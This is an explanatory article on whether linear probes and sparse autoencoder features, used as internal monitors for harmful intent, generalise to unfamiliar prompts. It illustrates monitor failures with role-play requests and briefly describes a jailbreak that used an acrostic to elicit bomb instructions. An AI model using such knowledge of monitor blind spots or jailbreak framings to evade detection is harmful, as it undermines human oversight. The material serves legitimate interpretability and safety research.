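# Do linear probes and sparse autoencoder features generalise out of distribution, and what do their failures say about a model's concepts?

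## Probes, sparse autoencoders and distribution shift

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are two methods for detecting concepts inside a language model, such as a topic, the truth of a statement or the harmful intent of a request. Both read the model's internal activations instead of its output, so they could serve as monitors and might detect a dangerous request even when the model answers it politely. Both are also fitted to particular data, and a detector that separates harmful from harmless requests well in one collection of prompts may do much worse in another. The reasons for such failures matter to anyone who wants to use these detectors, and may also reveal something about how the model organises what it has learned.

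### Activations

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the request "Explain how to open my neighbour's front door without a key", the model computes a long list of numbers for each token and updates that list at each layer. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, each activation holds 4,096 numbers.

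Most of the relevant studies read the residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its own output. Leaving aside a normalisation step, a layer of a standard transformer computes

h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms each token's vector separately. Because of attention, the activation at the last token can hold information about the whole request, even though that token is only a full stop. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) uses the last token's activation for this reason. Another option is to take the highest value across all the prompt's tokens.

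### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the probe as a tool for studying what each layer of a neural network contributes. To build one for harmful intent, a researcher collects prompts, labels each one 1 (harmful) or 0 (harmless), runs the model on them and stores one activation h per prompt. The probe turns each activation into a score:

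s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

The vector w has one weight for each number in the activation, and b is a constant. w is a direction in the space of activations. The score measures how far h lies along that direction, and b sets the threshold between "harmless" and "harmful".

Logistic regression finds the weights by converting the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and minimising a loss of −log p for a harmful prompt and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (2, −1), and the current weights are w = (1.5, 0.5) with b = −1. The score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives p = 0.82. If the prompt is harmful, the probe classifies it correctly, but p is 0.18 below 1, so training moves w a small step in the direction 0.18 × (2, −1), which raises the score. If the prompt is harmless, the error is 0.82, so training moves w a larger step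 in the opposite direction. Training makes thousands of these corrections to reach the final weights. A penalty on the sum of the squared weights (L2 regularisation) keeps any of them from growing very large.

A quicker method subtracts the average activation of the harmless prompts from that of the harmful ones and uses the result as w. Either way the probe is dense, meaning that all 4,096 numbers can contribute. If it scores well on prompts held back from training, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A good score does not show that later layers use the information, a distinction that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) insist on in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

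### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A 4,096-dimensional space can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model plausibly needs many more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis holds that models store the extra concepts as overlapping directions that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes interference, which is tolerable as long as few concepts are active at once. Superposition would lead some neurons to respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition is still a hypothesis, since such neurons can also arise without it.

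If the hypothesis is right, it should be possible to take an activation apart into the few directions that make it up, a task related to what mathematicians call compressed sensing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to do this from activations alone, without labels. It has two steps. Writing the activation as x, as most papers on SAEs do, the encoder computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

and the decoder computes the reconstruction Dz. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, a unit of the SAE, and gives that latent's activation strength. A row of W, together with an entry of b, determines when the latent switches on. The matching column of D is the direction that the latent contributes to the reconstruction, and the columns together form the SAE's dictionary. In an SAE that Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used on Llama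 3.1 8B, z has 65,536 entries, sixteen for every number in the activation.

For the request about the neighbour's door, nearly all of those entries should be zero. With invented values, a latent for locks and keys might be 3.1, one for break-ins 2.0 and one for instructions 1.2. The reconstruction is then 3.1 times the first latent's direction, plus 2.0 times the second's, plus 1.2 times the third's, plus a similar term for each of the other active latents.

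Training adjusts W, b and D to make the following loss small:

L = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activation strengths, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. Without the second term, the SAE could spread each activation over very many latents, which would explain nothing. If λ is too large, the SAE leaves out information. Counting the active latents would be a more natural penalty, but the count stays flat under tiny changes to the weights, so it provides no gradient for training. The columns of D have a fixed length of one because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking z and stretching D, without changing the reconstruction.

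The penalty also reduces the strengths of latents that should be active. Several later designs avoid this. TopK autoencoders, for instance, drop the penalty, keep the K strongest latents for each token and set the rest to zero, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*.

The loss has no term for harm, truth or any other human concept. After training, researchers work out what a latent stands for, usually by having a language model describe the texts that activate it most. Many papers call latents "features", a word also used for the concepts a model is supposed to contain, and whether the two coincide is an open question. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues left open whether models are really composed of such features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

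### From latents to a sparse probe

To use an SAE as a detector, researchers must choose which latents to read. They can do this with a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that uses at most k inputs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) developed the method for neurons, and others later applied it to latents. Trying every combination is impractical, since 65,536 latents form more than two billion pairs alone, so researchers rank the latents individually.

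Kantamneni and colleagues rank them by difference in means. They run the SAE on the training prompts, average each latent's strength over the positive examples and over the negative examples, and take the absolute difference:

difference for latent i = |mean of zᵢ over positives − mean of zᵢ over negatives|

They keep the k latents with the largest differences and fit a logistic regression on those. Suppose the break-in latent averages 2.4 on harmful prompts and 0.3 on harmless ones, a difference of 2.1, while a latent for questions averages 0.2 on harmful prompts and 1.6 on harmless ones, a difference of 1.4. If these are the two largest differences, a probe with k = 1 uses only the break-in latent. A probe with k = 2 adds the question latent with a negative weight, so phrasing a request as a question lowers its harmfulness score. Another method fits a regression on all the latents, with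 a penalty strong enough to leave about k of them with nonzero weights, and then refits on those.

### Scoring a detector with AUROC

The usual metric for all these detectors is AUROC, often shortened to AUC. It is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Suppose a probe scores three harmful prompts at 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5, and three harmless ones at 1.0, −0.5 and −2.0. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine harmful–harmless pairs, all except 0.5 against 1.0, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect detector reaches 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank the two classes the wrong way round.

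AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. This lets researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold, but it can hide a practical failure. If a new kind of prompt lowered all six scores by 5, the AUROC would still be 0.89, but a monitor that raises an alarm at scores above zero would miss every harmful prompt.

### New to the probe, to the SAE or to the model

Data are out of distribution when they come from a different distribution than the training data. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues point out in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* that three training datasets matter for detectors inside a language model: the language model's, the SAE's and the classifier's. An input can be out of distribution with respect to any of them.

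Inputs that are new to the probe are the easiest to arrange. For example, a researcher can train the probe on English prompts and test it on French prompts with the same meaning. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change in this way but the rule that assigns the labels stays the same.

It is easier to overlook that inputs are new to the SAE, because researchers often use one that has already been trained. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from the base version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as it processed pretraining documents. The study then applied the SAE to chat conversations in versions of the model that had been trained further. Both the kind of text and the model's weights had changed since the SAE was trained, and either change can produce activations that the SAE describes badly.

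It is hard to show that an input is new to a language model, because models train on so much text that few inputs are certainly unlike all of it. Suresh and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on simple children's stories with practically no spelling mistakes. They then put one typo into each of a chosen share of the words. Misspelt text is new to this model, though it would not be to a commercial one. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) uses a broader definition of novelty, which also counts text that is too complex for the model's capabilities.

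A role-play prompt can be in distribution for the language model but out of distribution for the probe or the SAE. Suppose we train a probe on plain requests, such as the one about the neighbour's door, and test it on this prompt: "You are Max, a burglar in a crime film. Stay in character and describe how you get through your neighbour's front door." Nothing in the probe's training set resembles this prompt, but the language model's training data included plenty of similar text, from film scripts to chats in which users assign the model a character. Whether the SAE's training data also included similar text depends on the SAE. The table assumes an SAE trained only on web documents, and a language model trained on web documents and then on chats.

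| Input | To the probe | To the SAE | To the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request in a chat | familiar | new | familiar |
| Role-play request in a chat | new | new | familiar |
| Page from a crime novel | new | familiar | familiar |
| Request in a newly invented cipher | new | new | new |

With an SAE trained on chats, the second row would probably read new, familiar, familiar. The columns are not fully independent. A probe receives only what the model computes, so an input that the model processes poorly may also produce an unreliable activation for the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) makes this point about very long prompts and conversations with many turns, which are known to be difficult for language models.

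### Few inputs or many

Before the comparisons were made, there was a good argument that sparse probes would cope better with unfamiliar data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues set out this argument in a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, dividing what a probe can learn into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is a pattern found only in the training examples, and enough data will remove it. A spurious correlation holds throughout the original distribution, so more data from that distribution will not remove it, but it fails in other distributions. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found one in their prompts about biological weapons, where instructions on academic formatting tended to accompany harmless requests.

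A dense probe can use its 4,096 weights to pick up such cues, including faint ones that help only in combination. A probe with one latent, or a handful, has far fewer ways to do so. Gurnee and colleagues had already argued that a low-capacity probe on neurons cannot memorise features that happen to correlate with the concept. The argument looked even stronger for SAEs, provided that their latents match the concepts the model uses. Harmful intent might then be a simple combination of a few latents, such as those for danger and violence, and a sparse probe would find those and ignore the rest.

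The case for dense probes begins with the information that sparse probes discard. The reconstruction Dz is never exact, and any probe built on the SAE's latents loses whatever the SAE leaves out. Choosing k latents discards most of what remains. If the dictionary has no latent for some part of harmful intent, a sparse probe has to approximate it with latents for other things, whereas a dense probe can use any direction in the activation. A sparse probe can also select the wrong latents. Smith and colleagues came to doubt their original argument partly because an accidental cue may have a clean latent of its own. Ranking by difference in means favours any latent that separates the training examples, which is why it promoted the question latent in the invented example above.

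Some ambiguities come from the training data, and neither kind of probe can resolve them. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. A probe trained on the names of politicians and other people may learn to detect anything political, while one trained on the names of politicians and random words may learn to detect people.

So when the probe trained on plain requests gives Max the burglar a low score, the score alone does not show whether the fault is in the probe or in the model's concept. The probe may have learned to detect the wording of plain requests. The model may also encode harmful intent differently inside a story, or "harmful intent" may be a category that observers use but that is not in the model's ontology, the set of distinctions its computations use.

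## What a failed detector could mean

Two results on SAEs from spring 2025 seemed to contradict each other. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. A linear probe handled unfamiliar jailbreaks almost perfectly, while sparse probes on SAE latents did worse. Meanwhile, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) followed computations inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features from a method closely related to SAEs. A commenter under the DeepMind post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, wrote "DeepMind says boo SAEs, now Anthropic says yay SAEs!" and admitted that this was a straw man of both sides. Those who replied debated why an SAE detector would fail on new data when a linear probe does not.

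### The exchange on LessWrong

One commenter suggested that there may be nothing wrong with an SAE whose latents fail on unfamiliar data where a linear probe works. On this view, the SAE may split activations into the elements that the model's computations use, but these need not match human categories. Nobody optimised the model to have concepts that hold up on unfamiliar data, so latents that track its concepts accurately will not hold up either. A linear probe can still work because the activations contain enough information about harmful intent, even if the model has no such concept or has one that does not extend to the new prompts.

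The commenter drew a weak prediction from this idea: if the model's own concepts fail on certain data, its performance on some tasks should drop on the same data, unless other features take over. The exception is reasonable, but it makes the prediction hard to refute. Suppose an SAE probe misses the request to Max the burglar and the model still refuses it. The idea could still be right if another latent, perhaps one for crime fiction, triggers the refusal. To test that, a researcher would have to find the latent and show that the refusal depends on it.

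Others disputed the premise. One replied that models rarely see the same text twice, so training does reward concepts that generalise. The original commenter answered that the web is full of duplicates, and that a lack of repetition does not in itself reward generalising to a different distribution. Alex Gibson thought duplicates hardly mattered, because even if only half the text were new, that half would reward general concepts.

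Much of this depends on how new the data are. A model can predict unseen film scripts without having concepts that would also work in a newly invented cipher. There is evidence that some concepts carry over widely. Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages and found that the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active in English, French and Chinese. Claude was already familiar with all three languages, however, so the result isn't evidence of how these features behave on text unlike its training data.

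Gibson also offered a rival explanation, that the SAE is at fault. Some concepts are discrete, such as the choice of a rhyme. When Claude has to rhyme with "grab it", it chooses "rabbit" before it starts the line. An SAE suits such choices because most of its latents are off at any time. Harmful intent may be more like a continuous summary of the whole text. An SAE can rebuild such a summary from a few active latents only by dividing the texts into clusters. A larger dictionary makes the clusters finer, until they are features of the dataset rather than of the model.

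Suppose an SAE splits harmful intent across fifty latents, for break-ins, poisons, phishing emails and so on. If the plain requests in a training set activate only thirty of them, a sparse probe can fit that set by choosing from those thirty. It will miss role-play requests that activate only the other twenty, even if the model uses a single direction for harmful intent for both kinds of request.

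Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* describes this kind of splitting in synthetic data containing spheres, donuts and Möbius strips. Under some settings the SAE "shattered" a shape, with a separate latent for each point. Under other settings a small set of shared latents covered all the points and worked as a coordinate system. The outcome depended on how many directions the SAE used for each reconstruction. Splitting is therefore a risk but not inevitable, and the idea that harmful intent is continuous is still a guess.

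### Four explanations

Smith and colleagues listed four possible reasons for their result. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help. It may be such a function, but the SAE may have learned the component concepts badly. The SAE may also lack some of the components altogether, and accidental cues may have clean latents of their own. The team suspected a mixture of these. They also considered that harmful intent might be a fuzzy category that depends on the labellers' values, but found it surprising that a linear probe would then generalise so well.

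Together with the LessWrong exchange, this list suggests four explanations for a failed detector:

- Learned correlate: the detector responds to something that accompanied the concept in its training data but does not in the new data.
- Faulty dictionary: the SAE has no suitable latents for the concept, because it split, blurred or omitted it.
- Changed encoding: the model has the concept in both sets of data but encodes it differently in the new one.
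- Missing concept: the model does not use the concept on the new data, and perhaps not anywhere.

Three ways of training a linear probe help to tell them apart. Researchers train a frozen probe on the original data, such as plain requests, and test it unchanged on the new data, such as role-play requests. They train and test a retrained probe on the new data to see whether the information is still there in linear form. They train a pooled probe on both sets to see whether one direction can serve both. The SAE probe in the table is also frozen. The table's last column refers to tasks for which the model needs the concept.

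| Explanation | Frozen linear probe | Retrained linear probe | Pooled linear probe | SAE probe | Model's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned correlate | fails | works | works | fails if it uses the correlate too | holds |
| Faulty dictionary | works | works | works | fails | holds |
| Changed encoding | fails | works | fails if the encodings conflict | fails | holds if later layers can use the new encoding |
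| Missing concept | fails, unless the activations still contain the information | as for frozen | as for frozen | fails | drops, unless other features take over |

The table rules out a changed encoding as the main problem in the DeepMind result, because the frozen linear probe worked. But a faulty dictionary and a missing concept can both produce a working linear probe and a failing SAE probe. Only the model's performance could distinguish them, and even that would be the same in both cases if other features take over. Gibson and the commenter who blamed the model's concepts disagree about which explanation is right, and no combination of probe scores can settle it.

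It is also hard to tell whether a probe failed because it learned a correlate or because the model's encoding changed. Suppose harmful intent adds 1 to the first number of an activation in plain requests and 1 to the second number in stories. A frozen probe that reads only the first number fails on stories, but a pooled probe with w = (1, 1) works on both. A pooled probe would also work if the model used one direction in both settings and the frozen probe had learned a cue instead. Pooling reveals a changed encoding only when the two encodings conflict, for example if harmful intent raises the first number in plain requests and lowers it in stories. With thousands of dimensions, two encodings can easily differ without conflicting, so a successful pooled probe is weak evidence for a single shared direction.

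An SAE probe that has learned a correlate of the concept may fail where the linear probe works, which can make the dictionary look faulty. Refitting the SAE probe on pooled data is a partial check. If the refitted probe works with the same number of latents, the dictionary probably contained what was needed. However, a dictionary that has split the concept into clusters could also pass, by supplying clusters for both kinds of prompt in the pooled data, and then fail on another kind.

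The model's performance is also an unreliable guide to whether it has a concept. The obvious task that needs a concept of harmful intent is refusing harmful requests, but jailbreaks are designed to prevent refusals. Anthropic studied one in which the model had to put together the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and ended up giving instructions for a bomb. The model had the concept, since it recognised the request as dangerous well before it refused, but features that promote grammar and consistency pushed it to finish its sentence first.

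### Features of the activations and features of the model

Activations can contain information about a concept even if the model does not use that information. Critics of SAEs therefore distinguish between features of the activations and features of the model. Features of the activations capture the statistical structure of the activations at a layer, and the best set describes those activations in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the variables its computations use. More precisely, if we draw the computation as a graph, with a node for each feature and an edge wherever one feature helps to compute another, the features of the model are those that make the graph as simple as possible, and together they make up the model's ontology.

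A detector can find structure that the model doesn't use, because activations reflect regularities in the data. If a model receives two numbers that always lie on a curve, but processes them separately, the curve will still appear in its activations. An SAE could learn a latent for each segment of the curve, and a probe could locate a point along it, even though no computation in the model uses the curve.

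An example with coloured shapes shows how an SAE's loss can favour the wrong features. Suppose a layer stores red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles by adding a colour direction to a shape direction. All four directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. A dictionary with latents for red, blue, square and circle needs two latents at strength 1 to rebuild a blue square, so the sparsity term in the loss is 2λ. A dictionary of the same size could have one latent for each combination. The blue-square latent's direction is then the sum of "blue" and "square", shortened to length one. It needs a strength of √2 to rebuild the blue square, so the sparsity term is about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the combinations because their sparsity term is lower.

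Suppose we fit detectors for "blue" on squares and test them on circles. A single-latent probe picks either the blue-square or the red-square latent. Both are zero for every circle, so the probe's AUROC is 0.5. A linear probe that subtracts the average red square from the average blue square works perfectly on circles, because the shape cancels out and leaves "blue" minus "red".

This is a small version of the DeepMind result, and it is consistent with two models. In one, later layers read colour and shape separately, so "blue" belongs to the model's ontology and the dictionary fails to capture it. In the other, later layers treat the four combinations as unrelated objects, so the latents match the model's ontology and "blue" is only an observer's category. Every probe scores the same on both models because their activations are the same.

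The critics conceded that SAEs do not always learn combinations. If three colours and three shapes are present at once, describing every pairing takes nine active latents, while separate latents for colours and shapes need only six. In both cases the SAE learns the sparser description, regardless of what later layers do with it.

Another objection was that the difference hardly matters. The effects of the red-square and red-circle latents on later layers add up to the effect of "red", so a researcher who knows about both has not misunderstood the model. The critics replied that the same argument applies to individual neurons, which describe the activation without any error but explain little. The dictionary was supposed to find the right units. The choice of units does matter for detectors, at least, because the one-latent probe for "blue" fails on circles.

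Detectors can also mislead when a computation is spread over several neurons. For example, a layer can approximate x² with the three neurons ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2). Adding them with weights 1, 2 and 2 gives exactly 0, 1, 4 and 9 for x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. For x = 2.5, the activation is (2.5, 1.5, 0.5) and the output is 6.5, close to the true 6.25. Later layers receive only this weighted sum, so only the direction (1, 2, 2) matters to them. The activations alone don't reveal that direction, and an SAE would probably learn others. But a probe for "x is greater than 2" can score perfectly by reading the third neuron, even on values it never saw in training, although the model uses that neuron only to compute the square.

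The missing direction is easy to find with information from outside the layer. The derivative of the output with respect to the three activations is (1, 2, 2) for every x, and some readers suggested using such gradients to find the direction. This works, but it supports the critics' point, because gradients contain information about later computations that the activations lack. The method is also much harder to use in a realistic layer, where 40,000 neurons might compute 80,000 functions in overlapping groups.

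Researchers can also change a feature and observe whether the output changes as expected. This can show that the feature's direction affects the model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model uses exactly that direction, because a nearby direction will have similar effects.

### Ontologies without a dictionary

The model may have no correct dictionary for an SAE to find, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. For example, a model could represent a thousand animals in a space of fifty dimensions, one for each attribute, such as size, furriness or tail length. "Elephant" would be a combination of attributes, and therefore a direction in this space. Some circuits would store facts about elephants and read the elephant direction. Others would read furriness, to work out whether a guest with allergies might react, or size, which the model also uses for houses.

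Both the animals and the attributes belong to this model's ontology, but they cannot form one dictionary in the usual sense. The active animals already add up to the whole activation, and so do the attributes, so including both at full strength would count everything twice. Halving all the strengths would correct the sum, but the values would no longer match what the circuits read, and a circuit for elephants would appear to depend on fifty attributes as well. An SAE has to use one description, so some of the circuits will look complicated.

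Sceptics objected that the attributes are the real units and "elephant" is just shorthand for a bundle of them. It is true that the model could not distinguish an elephant from a rabbit if both had exactly the same attributes, but the elephant circuits would still exist, and they would be hard to recognise in a description that listed only attributes. The model would also not need a separate label to detect elephants. In fifty dimensions, two unrelated directions typically overlap by about 1/√50, or 0.14, so a circuit can read "elephant" with tolerable interference.

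The example makes "does the model have this concept?" a less definite question. After further training, new circuits might read a slightly different elephant direction than the old circuits do. A probe could then match one group of circuits but not the other, and whether the model has two concepts of an elephant or one concept with a changed encoding would be partly a matter of definition.

Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in activation space. The strong feature hypothesis goes further and holds that a model's entire computation consists of operations on such directions, each with a meaning people can understand. One difficulty with this hypothesis is deciding what counts as a single concept, since "dog" and "greyhound" are both candidates. Another is that a computation may need intermediate variables that mean nothing outside it, like the counter in a program's loop.

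A system may also know something without representing it explicitly, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. A chess program may reliably choose the stronger of two moves by searching thousands of continuations, without any internal variable that stands for "this move is stronger". Similarly, a language model might respond appropriately to harmful requests through many small habits that never combine into a direction for harmful intent. Even a retrained linear probe could then fail while the model performed well. A researcher using the table would conclude that the concept was missing and that other features had taken over, although the model had the knowledge. A nonlinear encoding or a probe on the wrong layer or token would produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone would not establish that the knowledge is tacit.

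### Information, use and misrepresentation

Philosophers have long asked when an internal state represents something rather than merely correlates with it. Harding (2023) adapts three criteria from this literature in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for its task, and an activation must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property.

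Probes can test the information criterion. The information that activations h carry about a label Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Z | h) is what remains once the activation is known. If half of the prompts are harmful, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's expected loss is never lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the label. A bad probe proves nothing of the kind. If a frozen probe is confidently wrong on new data and its loss is 3 bits, the formula guarantees only "at least −2 bits", which is always true. A working probe thus shows that the information is there, while a failing one does not show that it is absent.

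To test whether a model uses information about a property, Harding proposes an intervention that reduces that information and leaves other properties unchanged. If the model uses the information, its output should get worse in an expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If it relies on information about singular and plural, removing that information should move both probabilities closer to 50%. A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might also count as worse, but it would not be evidence that the model had used the information. Nobody knows exactly how later layers decode an activation, so the intervention should confuse every plausible probe for the property, not only the one a researcher trained.

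Misrepresentation is another possible explanation, which the table left out. The model may have a concept of harmful intent and encode it in the usual way, but wrongly classify the request to Max as harmless fiction. The probe's low score would then accurately reflect the model's mistake. Harding says a shift in the inputs could cause such errors, though under some theories of representation these cases would not count as misrepresentation. Like a missing concept, the mistake could make a frozen probe fail and the model perform poorly. Researchers can test for misrepresentation by moving the activation towards "harmful" while leaving everything else unchanged. If the model now refuses, it was probably misrepresenting the request. If later layers do not use the concept, the correction should make no difference.

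Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, so a model could represent harmful intent in plain requests but not in role-play. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that this makes representations less useful as explanations. A map of Toronto should explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other, not just from the railway station to a shopping centre. Yetman's conditions for representation therefore include support for robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. A typo is surely a small change and a new cipher is not, but a fictional setting could count either way. Failing this condition would not prove that a representation is absent, because Yetman offers the conditions as sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary.

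Yetman also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, because accuracy alone does not determine success. A driver who stays on the highways does as well with a map that gets only the highways right as with a perfect map. A model's concept could likewise be good enough for the training distribution but wrong almost everywhere else, and the errors would not show until the inputs changed.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes standards for deciding whether something inside a model represents its beliefs about what is true. One standard is uniformity, which means that the same representation serves in different domains. Accuracy and coherence on a limited set of sentences are not enough, because many structures in the activations can satisfy them. Uniformity is a matter of degree, and the paper predicts that actual language models will fall somewhere between complete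 uniformity and none. The more uniform a representation is, the more safely researchers can use it to find out what a model believes in a new domain.

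## Theory and synthetic data: when there are more concepts than dimensions

A linear probe can fail on new data even if the model stores the concept in the same direction as before. Superposition can cause this, because the interference from overlapping directions depends on which other concepts are active. A new combination of familiar concepts may be enough to make the probe fail.

### Storing a concept and reading it

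The linear representation hypothesis holds that models store concepts as directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split it into two claims that researchers had often treated as one. Linear representation means that an activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here zᵢ is the strength of concept i in the text and aᵢ is its direction. Linear accessibility means that each concept also has a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·h is close to zᵢ on every text in some set. Putting the sum into the probe gives

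bᵢ·h = z₁(bᵢ·a₁) + z₂(bᵢ·a₂) + … + zₘ(bᵢ·aₘ)

For an accurate reading, bᵢ·aᵢ has to be close to 1 and the other products close to 0. If another concept's product is not close to 0, that concept interferes with the reading, raising it when the product is positive and lowering it when the product is negative.

Overlapping directions don't always cause interference. Garg and colleagues give the example of a "cat" direction and a "happy" direction that are not at right angles. A cat probe at right angles to "happy" still recovers "cat" perfectly, although it points in a somewhat different direction from "cat". In a plane, this works for two concepts but not three, because no probe can be at right angles to two different directions at once.

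Whether a concept is linearly readable also depends on the data. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls superposition linear if a linear decoder recovers the concept's strength to within a tolerance, and non-linear if only other decoders do. It measures recovery by R², the share of the variation in strength across the data that the decoder explains. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that recovery in this sense differs from exact recovery on every possible input. A concept can therefore pass the linear test on one distribution and fail it on another.

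### Three concepts in a plane

Suppose a model stores three concepts in two dimensions, at 0°, 120° and 240°:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Suppose concept 1 is harmful intent, concept 2 is locks and concept 3 is fiction. Each concept's strength lies between 0 and 1, and two concepts are active in each text. The training data contain harmful requests about locks (concepts 1 and 2) and harmless stories about locks (concepts 2 and 3), but no harmful fiction (concepts 1 and 3).

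The probe b = (1, 1/√3) fits these data well. Its dot products with the three directions are 1, 0 and −1, so it always computes z₁ − z₃.

| Active concepts | In the training data? | Probe's reading | True strength of concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | z₁ | z₁ |
| 2 and 3 | yes | −z₃ | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | no | z₁ − z₃ | z₁ |

With a harm threshold of 0.5, the probe makes no mistakes on the training data. In a new request to Max the burglar, he climbs through an open window, so no locks are involved. With z₁ = 0.9 and z₃ = 0.6, the activation is (0.6, −0.52) and the probe reads 0.3, below the threshold. It misses a clearly harmful request because fiction lowers the score.

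If both strengths vary evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses three quarters of the harmful fiction above the threshold, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%. It raises no false alarms, because the interference only lowers the reading. Its AUROC is 0.85, so it still ranks most pairs correctly, and a lower threshold would help. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) analysed a version of this example in which concept 1's direction is twice as long as the others. That halves the interference, and their formula gives 75% accuracy at the same angles. Their probe's errors were also all misses, which are worse than false alarms for a safety monitor.

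A probe retrained on harmful fiction would find b = (1, −1/√3), which reads z₁ perfectly there. But no single vector reads z₁ perfectly on all three pairs. The three directions add up to zero, so any probe's dot products with them also add up to zero, whereas a perfect probe's would have to be 1, 0 and 0. A compromise such as b = (1, 0), with the threshold lowered to 0.25, correctly classifies 87.5% of the pairs that include concept 1.

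So the frozen probe fails, the retrained probe works and the pooled probe falls short. This matches the pattern for a changed encoding in the earlier table of explanations, but the encoding here has not changed, since a₁ is the same direction in every text. Researchers who see this pattern in a real model therefore can't conclude that the model represents the concept differently in the new data, because crowding could also produce the pattern.

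### Recovering the concepts with sparse coding

The activation still contains the information about harmful intent, and a nonlinear method can extract it. Because the three directions add up to zero, adding the same amount t to all three strengths doesn't change the activation, so (0.6, −0.52) is compatible with strengths of (0.9 + t, t, 0.6 + t) for any t. Non-negative sparse coding finds the non-negative strengths that reproduce the activation with the smallest total. A negative t would make concept 2's strength negative, and a positive t would increase the total, so the solution is t = 0, which gives the correct strengths of (0.9, 0, 0.6). This method requires the three directions, but it doesn't require previous examples of this pair.

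If negative strengths were allowed in this example, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values would be (0.3, −0.6, 0), which gives concept 1 the same wrong value as the probe.

Compressed sensing is the theory of when such a recovery succeeds. Recovery requires that only a few concepts be active at once and that the directions be spread out enough to keep sparse combinations distinguishable. If a₁ lay between a₂ and a₃, for instance, a mixture of locks and fiction could produce the same activation as harmful intent alone, and no decoder could tell the two apart.

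Sparse coding algorithms usually reach the solution through many small corrections. A simple version begins by taking the dot product of the activation with each concept's direction and setting negative results to zero. In the example this gives (0.6, 0, 0.15). The right concepts are active, but their strengths are too low because a₁ and a₃ partly cancel out. The algorithm then subtracts the part of the activation that these strengths account for, repeats the step on the remainder, and adds the results to its estimates. The estimates become (0.675, 0, 0.45), then (0.825, 0, 0.49), and approach (0.9, 0, 0.6). Barin-Pacela and colleagues used FISTA, a faster algorithm of this type with a sparsity penalty, which typically takes 100 to 300 steps per activation.

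A standard SAE produces its estimate in a single pass. Researchers call this amortised inference because the search happens once, during training, instead of for every input. Each latent in a ReLU encoder is a linear probe whose negative readings are set to zero. In the example, ReLU(b·h) equals z₁ on both training pairs, so training on them would not push an SAE towards any other reading for harmful intent.

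A more powerful encoder doesn't solve this problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to an SAE's encoder in their version of the three-concept example. The SAE then recovered the strengths almost perfectly on familiar pairs, but it encoded every example of the unseen pair using combinations from its training data.

### How many dimensions are enough?

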